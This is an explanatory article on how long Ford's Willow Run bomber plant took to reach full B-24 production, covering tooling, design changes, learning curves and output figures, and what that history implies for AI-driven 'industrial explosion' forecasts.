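# Willow Run and the slow ramp of World War II mass production

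## What is a production ramp, and why do AI forecasters cite the Second World War?

Willow Run was a factory 35 miles west of Detroit, Michigan, where the Ford Motor Company built B-24 Liberator bombers during the Second World War. Construction began in the spring of 1941, and at its peak the plant employed more than 42,000 people. It is best known for its most productive months, in 1944, when it finished a four-engined bomber about once an hour. In the whole of 1942, however, it finished only 56 aircraft, according to *Willow Run Bomber Plant*, a photographic history by The Henry Ford, a museum in Dearborn.

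Engineers call a factory's climb from low output to high output a production ramp. Several AI researchers forecast that once machines can do human work, factories will build more factories at a pace no economy has yet seen. How long ramps take, and why, bears on that forecast. Some of these forecasters treat American war production as a precedent, but skeptics can cite the same record.

### The American position in 1940

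The United States began the decade with a small aircraft industry. It produced about 13,000 aircraft in 1940, fewer than half of them military, according to *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces. Before 1939, an order for fifty planes was considered large. Skilled mechanics assembled each aircraft in one place, making adjustments as they went. Strong isolationism in the 1930s had also discouraged expansion, and Air Force Magazine (2013) describes a pacifist campaign that painted the munitions industry as "merchants of death". In May 1940, as Germany overran western Europe, President Roosevelt asked for 50,000 military aircraft.

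The B-24, a bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft of San Diego, became one of the main products of the expansion that followed. It carried up to 8,000 pounds of bombs and a crew of up to ten, and more than 300,000 rivets held each plane together. Consolidated, Douglas, Ford and North American together built 18,482 B-24s, more than any other American warplane, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

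The Liberty ship was a plain, slow cargo vessel that could carry about 10,000 tons. American yards launched more than 2,700 of them between 1941 and 1945, all to one basic design. Workers assembled large sections away from the berth and then welded them together. Many of the yards were as new as Willow Run, which makes the ships a natural comparison for its bombers.

### Starting, climbing and growing

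A production ramp is the period in which a new plant goes from its first finished unit to its rated output, the steady rate its designers planned for. Management researchers define it slightly differently. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* treats it as the period from the end of product development to full-capacity production. Terwiesch and Xu (2004), in *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, describe a move from a small, laboratory-like setting to high-volume production.

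The length of Willow Run's ramp depends heavily on when the ramp is taken to start. Ford was copying a bomber that Consolidated had already developed, so measuring from the end of development would count all the months Ford spent putting up the building and making tools as part of the ramp. It is clearer to measure two periods. Time to first unit runs from the decision to build, or from groundbreaking, to the first finished product. Time to rate runs from that first product to rated output. The decision and the groundbreaking can be months apart, so a comparison of two plants has to use the same starting point for both.

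Terwiesch and Xu argue that a finished factory does not run at its rated output from the first day because a process never works at large volume quite as its written recipe prescribes. Engineers have to find and remove the discrepancies, and as they do, the share of good units rises and output rises with it. Deliberate experiments take up machines and workers that could have been making the product, so managers give up some output now to get more later. Firms also keep changing the process while they are still learning to run it, and a change can undo some of what they have learned. This problem was acute at Willow Run, where the government kept altering the bomber that Ford was trying to mass-produce.

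Both durations describe a single plant. An industry's growth combines all its plants, from those that have just opened to those that have run at full rate for years. People usually express it as a doubling time, which is how long output takes to double at its current growth rate. Total American airframe output, which *The Production Record* measures by weight, rose from 24.6 million pounds in 1940 to about 1.1 billion in 1944. That is a 45-fold increase, or one doubling roughly every nine months. Yet according to the same chapter, Ford got into production later than most other airframe makers.

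An industry's output can grow quickly even when each of its plants is slow to start. Suppose every plant needs two years to reach its rated output, and investors start one plant in the first quarter, two in the next, four in the one after, and so on. Two years later the industry's output begins to double every quarter, although no plant has become quicker to build or run. The delay postpones the growth but doesn't change its rate. A rapid rise in national output is therefore weak evidence about how long the next factory will take, and one slow factory is weak evidence about national output. The example assumes that somebody outside the industry can pay for the new plants and staff them.

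### The learning curve

Part of what happens during a ramp follows a regular pattern. Workers and managers get better at making a thing as they make more of it, and the labor that each unit needs falls by a roughly constant percentage every time the total number built so far doubles. The usual formula is

labor for the nth unit = a × n^(−b)

where a is the labor that the first unit takes and b sets how steeply labor falls. Doubling n multiplies the labor by 2^(−b), whatever n was to begin with. The learning rate, meaning the percentage saved at each doubling, is therefore 1 − 2^(−b).

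An imaginary company makes electric carts. Its first cart takes 1,000 hours of labor, and its learning rate is 20 percent, which corresponds to a b of about 0.32.

| Cart number | Hours of labor |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800 |
| 4 | 640 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 100 | 227 |
| 1,000 | 108 |

The savings come quickly at first and then slow. The second cart takes 200 fewer hours than the first, while the 1,000th takes only 119 fewer than the 100th.

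The formula came from aircraft manufacturing, and the engineer T. P. Wright published it in 1936. According to *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019), Wright measured labor in particular, whereas later writers have applied the rule to total cost. *Revisiting the Flying Fortress Learning Curve* reports that, despite years of data gathering, one of Wright's two cases covered fewer than 150 airplanes and the other fewer than 40. Wartime plants built thousands of identical aircraft, far beyond the range in which Wright had observed the rule.

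Papers write this curve in different ways, and mixing the conventions causes errors. The formula above gives the labor for one particular unit. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), which estimates the cost of future fusion reactors, writes the same curve with a negative b and uses it for the average cost of all units so far. In the cart example, the 100th cart takes 227 hours, while the first hundred average about 325. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* reports that the economist William Nordhaus put realistic values of the exponent between 0 and 0.5. An exponent of 0.5 means a saving of 29 percent per doubling.

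The formula does not include time. Suppose the cart company employs 100 people who each work 160 hours a month, and that labor is its only constraint. It finishes its 1,000th cart after about ten months, by which time it can make almost 150 a month, compared with 16 a month at the pace of the first cart. With 1,000 workers, it would reach that point in one month on the same curve. A company whose tools have not arrived cannot finish its first cart, so it does not move along the curve. A steep fall in labor per unit can therefore accompany a short ramp or a very long one, so a wartime learning rate does not by itself measure how fast production grew.

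### The industrial explosion

The forecast that brings AI researchers to this history is called the industrial explosion. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from an organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In the first of its three stages, AI systems direct human workers. Robots then replace those workers, and eventually very small machines take over much of the building. Forethought calls the analysis rough and expects this loop to start later and run more slowly than a similar loop in software, partly because people cannot copy a factory instantly, as they can a trained AI system.

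In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, sets out the economic reasoning. A modern economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and building many more factories would be pointless because there would be nobody to staff them. If industry could manufacture its workers as well as its machines, most output could go into further capacity. Binder assumes no new science, only AI that can do the cognitive work people do, and calculates from American industrial statistics that physical output could then double about once a year.

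Ramp speed enters at this point. Suppose an automated economy would double every year if each new factory worked from the day somebody ordered it. Now let each factory take two years to reach its rated output. The factories that come on line today are the ones the economy could afford two years ago, when it was smaller, so growth slows down. It settles at one doubling every two years: output two years back was half of today's, so the economy adds capacity at half the pace relative to its size. In general the growth rate g solves

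g = k × e^(−gL)

where k is the growth rate without any delay and L is the delay. A delay of one year stretches the doubling time from 12 months to about 19.

When an industry's investors came from outside, a delay only postponed its growth. Here the economy pays for new factories out of the production of its old ones, so a delay lowers the growth rate itself until the delay is shortened. Robots that build robot factories can multiply only as fast as new factories come into production. Proponents know this, and Binder includes construction lags and still finds a doubling time well under two years. Forethought warns that cutting the construction time of a factory from a year or two to a few weeks would be very expensive and probably needs better technology than exists today. It is still unclear how long the lag would be when money is plentiful and the need is urgent.

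### Two readings of one war

Nobody has observed an economy whose machines build their own successors, so forecasters look for the nearest precedent. The Second World War is the obvious comparison because it brought a sudden, enormous demand for complicated goods, and governments were ready to pay almost anything for them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report from the research group Epoch AI, uses wartime output of fighter planes, tanks and synthetic rubber to estimate how quickly robot production might respond to such a demand. Binder's method also has a connection to war, since it uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed these tables in the 1930s, and American military planners later used them to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

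Some forecasters cite the war as evidence that industry can quickly switch to making new products. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, notes that car companies switched to planes and tanks within a few years and suggests that car factories could switch to robots in the same way. A LessWrong commenter on the piece agreed that the war "seems like the right comparison" for a scale-up under human management. AI 2027 is a forecasting scenario in which AI systems surpass human researchers and then transform industry. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, written by a contributor to the scenario, presents Ford's Willow Run plant as a precedent for that industrial transformation. The essay credits the plant's speed to near-unlimited money and government support, capable managers, and Ford's existing ability to build and staff factories. The scenario supposes that superintelligent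 AI could do in one year what took three in the 1940s, though the essay's author is skeptical of this.

The war can also be read as proof of delay. Ford had money, official backing and more mass-production experience than almost any other company, yet Willow Run produced next to nothing in its first year of operation. Denain and Rivière, who draw on the war for evidence of fast growth, also point out that synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with massive government capital. They distinguish the wait for new factories from the growth that follows, and expect the wait to keep robot output near its existing trend at first. Similar doubts arise without reference to the war. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI systems could sustain themselves with no human labor. Cotra, an AI researcher, thinks it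 more likely than not within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance within twenty years below 10 percent, pointing to machines that work but have spread slowly. Sidewalk delivery robots that ran well six years earlier are still not everywhere, and Lee expects Waymo's driverless taxis to need years more to replace most ordinary ones.

Much of the disagreement over Willow Run is about whether three years is fast or slow. Astral Codex Ten measures from the government's request to the production of one bomber an hour and finds this remarkably quick, which it was by the standards of 1941. But an economy that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, and a forecast of such growth would fail if factories took that long to deliver.

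## How long did Willow Run take to build a bomber an hour?

Ford took a little over three years to go from the government's first letters of intent, in February 1941, to building roughly a bomber an hour, in the spring of 1944. The first aircraft appeared about halfway through that period. Published dates and totals disagree, partly because some writers count only complete aircraft while others include the sets of parts that Ford shipped to other companies. The Army Air Forces' statistics are the best check on these figures.

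### From parts supplier to bomber factory

Government officials first approached Ford about making only parts and subassemblies for the B-24, according to The Henry Ford. Early in 1941 Charles Sorensen, who ran Ford's production, went to San Diego with the company's president, Edsel Ford, to see how Consolidated built the aircraft. Strategos' *A Bomber An Hour* reprints Sorensen's account of the trip from a memoir. Consolidated did its final assembly outdoors on a steel fixture, which the heat distorted so much that no two planes came out alike, so Ford's uniform wing sections would not have fitted them.

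Sorensen spent that night in a hotel room with notes on Consolidated's labor force, working out the time and floor space each unit of the bomber would need. By about four in the morning he had a pencil sketch of a building a mile long and a quarter of a mile wide. He estimated that the existing method would produce one bomber a day and Ford's would produce one an hour. Ford had never built a B-24 when he made this estimate, and the public came to judge the plant by it.

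The government's own plan was more modest. History of War's *Liberator Production Pool* traces it to the autumn of 1940, when the Air Corps, then the Army's air arm, decided to add 100 B-24s a month to Consolidated's output. Ford would make 100 knock-down kits a month, each a set of B-24 sections. Workers would assemble half of the kits at a new Consolidated plant in Fort Worth, Texas, and half at a new Douglas plant in Tulsa, Oklahoma. The companies signed contracts in February and March 1941. *Chronology*, a timeline of the plant's war years, gives 21 February as the date of the letters of intent to Ford, in which the Air Corps undertook to buy B-24s.

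That spring the planners raised the target from 100 aircraft a month to 350. Fort Worth and Tulsa would each assemble 75 a month from Ford's kits, and Ford would build 200 complete bombers a month itself, in a plant more than twice as large as first planned. Ford did not receive formal permission to assemble whole aircraft until October 1941, six months after breaking ground.

Willow Run therefore had two targets. Its share of the government's plan was 200 bombers and 150 kits a month, or about 13 bombers or kits per working day. Sorensen's target of a bomber an hour meant 18 complete aircraft a day, since the plant worked two nine-hour shifts.

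### The first aircraft

Ford broke ground on 18 April 1941, according to *Chronology*, although The Henry Ford puts the start of construction in March. Five main contractors built the plant in sections, and workers sealed off the finished parts with plywood partitions so that production could start there while construction continued next door. Some areas were operating by September 1941. Business Insider reports that the plant completed its first piece of a B-24 two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, which would be 9 December.

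Edsel Ford had promised that the bombers would be flying by May 1942. Business Insider reports that an aircraft known as Bomber Ship 01 took off from the field beside the plant on 15 May, so in a narrow sense he kept his word. However, *Chronology* dates the plant's first B-24 to 10 September 1942. Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945*, which credits a retired historian of the plant, also dates the start of Ford's production to that month.

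September is the better date for the start of the ramp. A company can build one aircraft largely by hand long before its assembly line works, and there is no sign that more bombers followed Ship 01 that summer. Measured to September, the time to first unit was nearly 19 months from the letters of intent, or nearly 17 from groundbreaking. Both figures are four months shorter if the May aircraft counts as the first unit.

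Willow Run produced very few aircraft even after September. The Henry Ford museum counts 56 for 1942, but ibiblio's *Aircraft and Equipment*, the aircraft chapter of the Army Air Forces' Statistical Digest, gives an official figure of 24 acceptances. The government recorded an acceptance when it formally took a finished aircraft, so bombers that Ford had built but not yet handed over in December would explain some of the gap. The museum may also have counted kits. Both figures are far below the 1,123 B-24s that Consolidated's San Diego plant delivered that year.

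### Complete bombers and kits

Most of the disagreement over Willow Run's total comes from the kits. Ford built 6,792 complete bombers and 1,893 kits, which add up to the 8,685 that many accounts quote. Sorensen's memoir gives 8,800, which doesn't match the total with or without the kits. Each kit, shipped on two tractor-trailers, held about 80 percent of a finished B-24's parts. If a kit counts as four-fifths of an aircraft, Ford's output equaled about 8,300 bombers.

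Official statistics count the B-24s assembled from Ford's kits under the plants that finished them. The ibiblio figures for San Diego, Fort Worth, Tulsa, Dallas and Willow Run add up to exactly the national total of 18,190, so the 1,893 bombers built from kits must already be included in the Fort Worth and Tulsa figures. It is fair to count the kits when measuring how much Ford made, but adding them to the other plants' output counts the same aircraft twice.

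The table below gives complete aircraft only. Shares and averages are calculated from the official acceptances.

| Year | Accepted from Willow Run | Accepted from all B-24 plants | Willow Run's share | Willow Run's monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from September) | 24 | 1,164 (whole year) | 2% | 6 |
| 1943 | 1,291 | 5,214 | 25% | 108 |
| 1944 | 3,991 | 9,519 | 42% | 333 |
| 1945 (to June) | 1,486 | 2,117 | 70% | 248 |
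| Total | 6,792 | 18,014 | 38% | |

Ford was late with the kits as well as the bombers. Fort Worth and Tulsa were ready to assemble aircraft in 1942 but delivered only 17 B-24s between them that year. According to History of War, Consolidated had to send kits from San Diego to both plants while Ford sorted out its own production. Ford's delay therefore held up two other factories, so the annual figures for Willow Run alone understate the delay's effect.

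### Twenty a day by Christmas

Output doubled about every six weeks in early 1943. By The Henry Ford's count, the plant built 37 planes in January, 70 in February, 96 in March and 146 in April.

Edsel Ford made his boldest forecast in February, when senators from the Truman Committee, which investigated waste in war production, came to the plant to find out why it was so far behind. They blamed design changes and a shortage of workers. *Delay In Willow Run Production* (1943), a report in New Zealand's Northern Advocate, says Ford told them that the plant would turn out 20 bombers a day before the end of the year. That would be 520 aircraft in a month of 26 working days. If output had kept doubling every six weeks after April, the plant would have reached that rate in July.

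Instead, progress seems to have stalled. Workers celebrated the 1,000th bomber on 3 November. The Henry Ford's figures add up to 405 aircraft by the end of April, which leaves 595 for the six months from May to October, or about 99 a month, a third below the April figure. The museum describes output as climbing steadily throughout the year, which is consistent with its numbers only if the early months include kits and the 1,000 does not.

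A real stall is plausible because officials were impatient with Ford that summer. On 11 August the Army Air Forces confronted the company over its repeated failure to meet production schedules, according to *Chronology*. In September the Air Forces' Materiel Command, which bought the aircraft, suggested that the government take over the factory, according to History of War.

By the end of December the government had accepted 1,315 complete bombers from Willow Run. If the 1,000 bombers of early November were all complete aircraft, Ford delivered the other 315 in about 50 working days, or roughly six a day. Edsel Ford had promised 20 a day, but even in its best month the plant averaged about 17 complete bombers per working day. Strategos lists a peak of 25 units a day, but that figure may be for a single day or include kits.

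### One every 63 minutes

The bomber-an-hour rate dates from the spring of 1944. The Henry Ford museum reports that Ford's employees built 453 airplanes in 468 hours that April, working two nine-hour shifts a day, six days a week. The museum gives this as one bomber every 63 minutes, but its figures work out to one every 62.

The rate of one bomber every 63 minutes makes sense only if it counts only the hours when shifts were working. Popular accounts sometimes add that the line kept this up 24 hours a day, seven days a week, but that would have produced 686 bombers in 30 days, and no source credits Willow Run with a month like that. All five B-24 plants together delivered 964 in May 1944, their best month of the war. Sorensen makes the same assumption about working hours in his memoir, where he equates one Liberator an hour with 18 bombers a day.

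The other figure given for the best month is 428 aircraft. At 63 minutes each, they would take about 450 hours, or 25 days of two nine-hour shifts. April 1944 had five Sundays, leaving 25 working days. Building 453 aircraft in 468 hours would have taken 26 days, so either Ford's employees worked on a Sunday or the museum's figure is for a different period.

Writers also disagree about when the peak came. History of War puts the 428 in August 1944. *Chronology* dates the peak, with its 63-minute rate, to March, as does The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*. The Statistical Digest gives acceptances by plant only for whole years, and its monthly figures combine all B-24 plants, so it does not directly show which month was Willow Run's peak.

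Two calculations suggest that the 428 bombers were built in April rather than August. August had 27 working days, so building 428 then would have meant one every 68 minutes. The five plants together built 890 B-24s in April, and subtracting 428 leaves 462 for the other four, almost exactly their monthly average for the year. Subtracting 428 from August's 741 leaves only 313. That would be a sharp drop from their usual output, though it is possible because the government was starting to wind those plants down.

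The peak also slightly overstates the plant's speed. Willow Run delivered 3,991 complete bombers in 1944. If it worked two nine-hour shifts every day but Sunday, that was one every 85 minutes. Averaged over every hour of the year, it was one every two hours and 12 minutes. Counting the kits Ford made at the same time would shorten both intervals.

None of these numbers is the time it took to build a bomber. They measure the gap between one finished aircraft and the next. How long a single bomber spends in assembly also depends on how many others are on the line with it:

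time on the line = aircraft on the line × gap between finished aircraft

If 60 bombers were on the line at once and one left the building every 63 minutes, each would spend 63 working hours there, or three and a half days of two shifts. A plant can have hundreds of half-built aircraft and thousands of workers and still deliver almost nothing, because it has to fill the line before the first bomber comes off the end. A missing part at one station can also hold up all the aircraft behind it.

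### Measuring the ramp

How long Willow Run took to reach full production depends on which of its two targets is used. Official acceptances ran at about 160 bombers a month in the last weeks of 1943 and averaged 333 a month in 1944, so Ford probably passed the government's target of 200 complete bombers a month around the turn of the year. It came close to Sorensen's target of a bomber an hour in April 1944.

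| Measure | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first unit, from letters of intent | 21 February 1941 | 10 September 1942 | nearly 19 months |
| Time to first unit, from groundbreaking | 18 April 1941 | 10 September 1942 | nearly 17 months |
| Time to rate, at 200 complete bombers a month | September 1942 | around January 1944 | about 16 months |
| Time to rate, at a bomber an hour | September 1942 | April 1944 | about 19 months |

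Willow Run reached a bomber an hour about 38 months after the letters of intent. Starting the ramp with the May 1942 aircraft would move four months from the first period to the second without changing the total. The total is also more useful to a buyer, because an order placed in February 1941 brought very few bombers before 1943, however the time is divided.

Sorensen, however, wrote in his memoir that Willow Run "took two years to build and came through on schedule". In April 1943, two years after groundbreaking, the plant made 146 aircraft by the museum's count, about a third of its peak monthly output. It reached a bomber an hour a year later.

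Ford hoped to go faster still. When employees finished their 6,000th B-24, counting kits, in September 1944, the company was planning for 650 a month, or one every 45 minutes. The government then cut its orders sharply because the war against Japan called for the larger B-29. Some later accounts report the planned output as actual output. A caption in The Henry Ford's *B-24 Liberator Assembly Line at Ford Willow Run Bomber Plant* gives the plant's output as 650 bombers a month by the end of 1944, but all the B-24 plants together delivered 469 that December. A company history that San Diego State University hosts gives a figure of 540 a month by the end of the war, but the whole country's best month for B-24s in 1945 was March, with 436.

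Production stopped on 28 June 1945, according to *Chronology* and The Henry Ford. Some sources give other dates, including May, when the government ended Ford's contract, and July. The official tables on ibiblio support June, listing 196 B-24s accepted that month and none afterwards. Willow Run kept producing bombers for only about 14 months after it first came close to one an hour, and the government was cutting its orders for much of that time. Even so, Ford delivered 5,477 of its 6,792 complete bombers in the last 18 months of production.

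## Why did tooling and design changes slow Willow Run?

Ford was using parts of the Willow Run building by September 1941, but the first B-24 did not leave the assembly line until a year later. Ford spent most of that year making drawings and tools, because Consolidated had few that suited mass production. Once bombers were coming off the line, the Army Air Forces kept changing the design, and each change made some of the new tools useless. Ford blamed these changes for its poor output, while its critics replied that Ford had chosen a production method that could not accommodate design changes.

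### How aircraft companies worked before the war

Aircraft companies made their parts in job lots, small batches produced as needed. *The Production Record* notes that they made little attempt to divide an aircraft into subassemblies, sections that separate teams can finish before final assembly. If a panel was slightly too long, the mechanics assembling the plane trimmed it.

This method made sense for an order of fifty aircraft. It needed few special tools, and design changes were easy because a foreman could explain them to the mechanics and alter a pattern. However, foremen often changed the tools without correcting the drawings, which fell out of date. Draftsmen also left out tolerances, the permitted error in each dimension, because skilled workers knew what would fit.

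Ford's staff were startled by how Consolidated built airplanes in San Diego. According to Sherman and Shackman's *Willow Run's Glory Days*, a toolmaker who went there with the first 240 Ford employees recalled that the company used "plumb bobs and levels". One landing gear pivot was made of about half a dozen pieces of steel, a couple of large tubes and some flat plates, held together by nearly a hundred welds, and inspectors had to X-ray every weld. Ford's engineers replaced the pivot with three castings.

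Hand fitting also hides small errors. If ten parts sit end to end and each is a hundredth of an inch too long, together they are a tenth of an inch too long, and a mechanic can file down the last one. On a moving line nobody has time for that, so every part has to fit without adjustment. Ford's parts also had to fit in Fort Worth and Tulsa, where other companies' workers assembled its kits.

### Breaking down the bomber

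Sorensen believed that the same fundamentals applied to mass-producing cars and four-engined bombers. In the memoir extract reprinted in Strategos' *Willow Run*, the first step was to break the plane's design into units. Ford's staff divided the B-24 into 11 major assemblies and split these into 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. Separate areas of the plant built the wings, fuselage, nose, tail and engine housings, and overhead cranes carried the finished sections to the final line.

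The Henry Ford's *Flow Chart for B-24 Production at the Willow Run Bomber Plant, 1944* describes that line. Workers joined each fuselage to a center wing section and landing gear. The aircraft then moved along four parallel lines, where workers added the noses and tails. The four lines merged into two for the wingtips and engines, then into one for finishing and fueling. At one bomber every 63 minutes, an aircraft could stay at each station for about four hours and 12 minutes on the four parallel lines, but only 63 minutes on the final line.

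An assembly line runs no faster than its slowest station, so engineers had to divide the work into pieces that took almost equal time. If a new piece of equipment added 20 minutes at a fully occupied station on the final line, the plant would finish a bomber every 83 minutes instead of every 63 and lose about a quarter of its output. To avoid this, engineers would have to move work between stations.

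Assembly Magazine reports that the plant had 136 conveyors, and that new procedures cut the production time for each wing assembly from 13 days to one hour. The hour is more plausibly the time between finished wings than the time each wing took. Ford could reach such a rate only after it had accurate drawings, a tool for almost every part and a frame for almost every joint.

### Redrawing the aircraft

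Consolidated's drawings covered only about 80 percent of the B-24, and many of them were inconsistent. According to Trainor's *How Ford's Willow Run Assembly Plant Helped Win World War II*, Sorensen sent teams of 70 engineers and draftsmen back and forth between Michigan and San Diego for six months. They encountered unfamiliar symbols and found that some information existed only in the memories of Consolidated's foremen. Ford eventually had two Liberators flown to Dearborn, where its staff took them apart piece by piece.

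Ford redrew the whole aircraft, turning about 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 (25,000 according to Strategos). The new set was larger because Ford needed drawings for workers who had never worked on an aircraft and couldn't guess a missing dimension as an experienced mechanic could. Trainor puts the resulting blueprints at five million square feet, more than the plant's floor area.

A machinist can make a flat plate or a shaft from a few numbers, but a bomber's skin curves in more than one direction, so ordinary drawings were not enough. Aircraft makers defined these surfaces by lofting, which means drawing them at full size. Loftsmen drew cross-sections of the wing or fuselage at regular intervals. Toolmakers used these to build a steel skeleton, covered it in plaster to make a model of the surface, and shaped tools to match the model. According to AirCorps Aviation, a restorer of wartime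 aircraft, the factories kept the original layouts on huge plates of metal or wood and cut templates from them for making dies.

An error in the layout would pass into every tool made from it, so toolmakers could not safely get far ahead of the loftsmen. Lofting also continued after production began. The Henry Ford's photograph *Draftsmen Working in the Lofting Division for B-24 Assembly* dates from 6 October 1942, almost a month after the first bomber left the line.

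### Thirty thousand dies

Ford knew more than almost anyone about dies, the shaped metal tools that press sheet metal into parts. But its existing dies were for car parts, and the B-24 had about 30,000 different components. Counts of its total parts range from 450,000 to more than 1.2 million, probably because writers disagree about what to include.

Sherman and Shackman report that the bomber required more than 30,000 stamping dies, as many as eight or nine car model changes would require. Car companies kept a model fixed for at least a year, so Ford was doing most of a decade's retooling for one model in little more than a year. Some 900 people worked on the tool designs day and night, seven days a week. Trainor puts the group at 1,000 and says the work took almost a year. The designs included 1,600 machine tools, which cut and drill metal, when war plants across the country were competing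 for such tools.

The group also designed 11,000 fixtures, some of them 60 feet tall. A fixture or jig is a frame that holds parts in exact position while workers drill or rivet them. Most car parts are heavy and stiff enough for a worker to hold together and fasten, but aircraft skins are thin, flexible aluminum sheets with narrow overlaps where they join. A whole section of wing or fuselage therefore has to stay in a frame until it has enough rivets to keep its shape. IPMS/USA's *The Consolidated B-24 Liberator*, a review of a production history by William Wolf, reports that Ford designed a fixture for nearly every operation in its subassemblies.

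Ford had already learned that its car tooling was of little use for making aircraft. When it prepared to make Pratt & Whitney aircraft engines at its Rouge complex near Detroit, its existing tools met only about a tenth of the need, and it had to build the rest. Aircraft engines required much more precise machining than car engines because they had to produce far more power for their weight. The bomber's parts also had to be accurate to thousandths of an inch.

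The Army had foreseen this kind of delay. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* describes "educational orders", small production contracts meant to give a company practice in making an unfamiliar weapon. The War Department had sought approval for such a program since 1927, partly because tooling could hold up quantity production. According to Wolf's history, Ford received a contract for one complete "educational" B-24. That contract may account for the lone bomber that flew in May 1942, but building one aircraft could not show whether 30,000 dies would work.

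### Hard dies and soft dies

Aircraft companies usually pressed aluminum with dies cast from soft metal. These dies were cheap and quick to make, and a foundry could melt one down when the part changed, but they wore out sooner than steel dies. Ford used hard steel dies, as it did for cars.

Accounts of how well the steel dies worked conflict. Trainor writes that they damaged the softer aluminum, and that Ford had to throw out dies and machine tools and redesign them, at a cost of millions of dollars. The Henry Ford museum calls the decision to use steel dies controversial but concludes that they were more precise, longer lasting and "perfectly safe". Henry Ford founded the museum, so it is not a neutral source. Both accounts could be accurate for different periods, because the early dies may have marked the metal before Ford corrected them. Wolf's history has one section on the advantages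 Ford expected from hard dies and another on how it overcame their disadvantages.

The choice between steel and soft dies depends as much on cost as on scratches. Suppose a steel die costs $5,000 more than a soft one and saves $2 of finishing work on each part. If every bomber needs one such part, the steel die pays for itself after 2,500 bombers. At Sorensen's rate of 18 bombers a day, that would take a little over five months. At the 1943 average of 108 complete bombers a month, it would take almost two years, not counting kits. If the Army altered the part before then, Ford would never recover the money. Steel dies were therefore a poor choice for Willow Run's first-year output, though they suited the output Sorensen had promised.

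Steel dies also delayed the start. They take longer to make than soft dies, and Ford needed thousands of them before it could build a bomber from its own parts. A company using soft dies could have started sooner, then switched to steel for the parts whose designs turned out to be stable.

### Why the Army could not stop changing the bomber

Car companies finish designing a car before they equip the factory. In 1940 the aircraft makers asked the government for a similar design freeze so that they could standardize parts and schedule production at steady rates. The Air Corps considered building its expansion around a few proven models, but *The Production Record* calls this hope "an illusion". American aircraft had to fight in deserts and in the Arctic, against enemies who were improving their weapons. Crews needed more armor, guns or fuel, and the equipment for finding targets changed especially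 fast.

The armed services standardized many smaller items, such as bolts, pumps, engines and propellers, but whole aircraft kept changing. Trainor writes that the Air Force ordered more performance and safety upgrades for the B-24 than for any other American warplane. Strategos lists ten model changes in six years and thousands of running changes, which are alterations made without waiting for a new model. Consolidated and the Army made these decisions, and Ford had no say in them.

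A design change that takes a few hours in a job shop, where a foreman shows the mechanics what to do differently on the next aircraft, can take weeks on an assembly line. At Willow Run, draftsmen had to correct the drawing for the part and for everything that touched it. If the shape had changed, loftsmen had to redo the layout, and toolmakers had to make a new die and alter the fixtures. Parts from the old die became scrap or needed rework. Engineers then had to retime the stations, and supervisors had to teach the new operation to people who had only recently learned the old one.

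Design changes multiplied the work at Chrysler, another car company. During the war, it had to make more than 6,000 changes to an aircraft engine it was producing, which resulted in nearly 50,000 separate change orders, about eight for each change.

Factories limited the disruption by saving up design changes. Warbirds and Airshows' *WWII Aircraft Manufacturing* explains that early attempts to make running changes left people unsure what equipment each aircraft contained. Manufacturers therefore built aircraft in blocks of perhaps 25 identical planes and introduced changes between blocks. Larger blocks allowed the line to run faster. If each new block stopped a line for ten hours, and the line otherwise finished a bomber every 63 minutes, blocks of 25 would raise the average gap between bombers to 87 minutes and cut output by more than a quarter. With blocks of 200, the average gap would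 be 66 minutes and the loss under 5 percent. But the last bombers in a block of 200 would lack improvements that the Army may have wanted months earlier.

### The B-24E and the B-24H

Tooling at Willow Run took so long that Ford's first model there, the B-24E, was generally obsolete by the time it came off the line. Trainor writes that the Army judged the 1942 aircraft unfit for combat and assigned them to training bases, patrols and transport. Most later B-24Es also became trainers, so much of Ford's early output never reached a combat squadron.

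Its replacement, the B-24H, carried a powered gun turret in the nose. Fitting the turret required many structural changes, and the nose was already the most complicated section of the bomber. According to the IPMS/USA review, the nose held 13,000 feet of wiring and 2,000 electrical and plumbing connections. The first B-24Hs left Willow Run in late June 1943, slightly behind schedule.

By the time it switched to the B-24H, Ford had built 490 complete B-24Es and supplied parts for another 311 as kits, 801 in total, which is presumably why Wolf's history calls the switch the "801 Change". North American's plant in Dallas added the same type of turret after only 25 aircraft, so it had used its earlier nose tooling far less. Ford had invested much more in the old design, but could spread the cost over 801 aircraft.

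These numbers also help explain the apparent stall at Willow Run in the summer of 1943. The Henry Ford museum counts 405 aircraft by the end of April, and Sherman and Shackman give 190 for June. If May's output was between April's and June's, the total at the end of June was between about 740 and 785, close to the 801 at which the model changed. The early monthly figures must therefore include kits. Sherman and Shackman confirm this for 1942, when other companies assembled most of the 56 aircraft that the museum credits to Ford. But the 1,000 bombers that workers celebrated in November must have been complete aircraft.

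On this reading, output of complete bombers kept rising through the change of model. Ford finished about 490 by the end of June, another 510 or so by early November, and 315 in the last two months of the year. But growth slowed. Output had been doubling every six weeks but rose only 30 percent between April and June. That slowdown began before any B-24H left the line, so the change of model cannot fully explain it, although preparing the new tools may already have taken people away from other work.

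A change of model did not always delay production. Ford built its first B-24J, the next version, in April 1944, probably the plant's month of peak output. The J had changes to its turrets and other defensive equipment, but the nose turret was already in place. By then Ford also had a year and a half of experience changing the line.

### Finishing the bombers elsewhere

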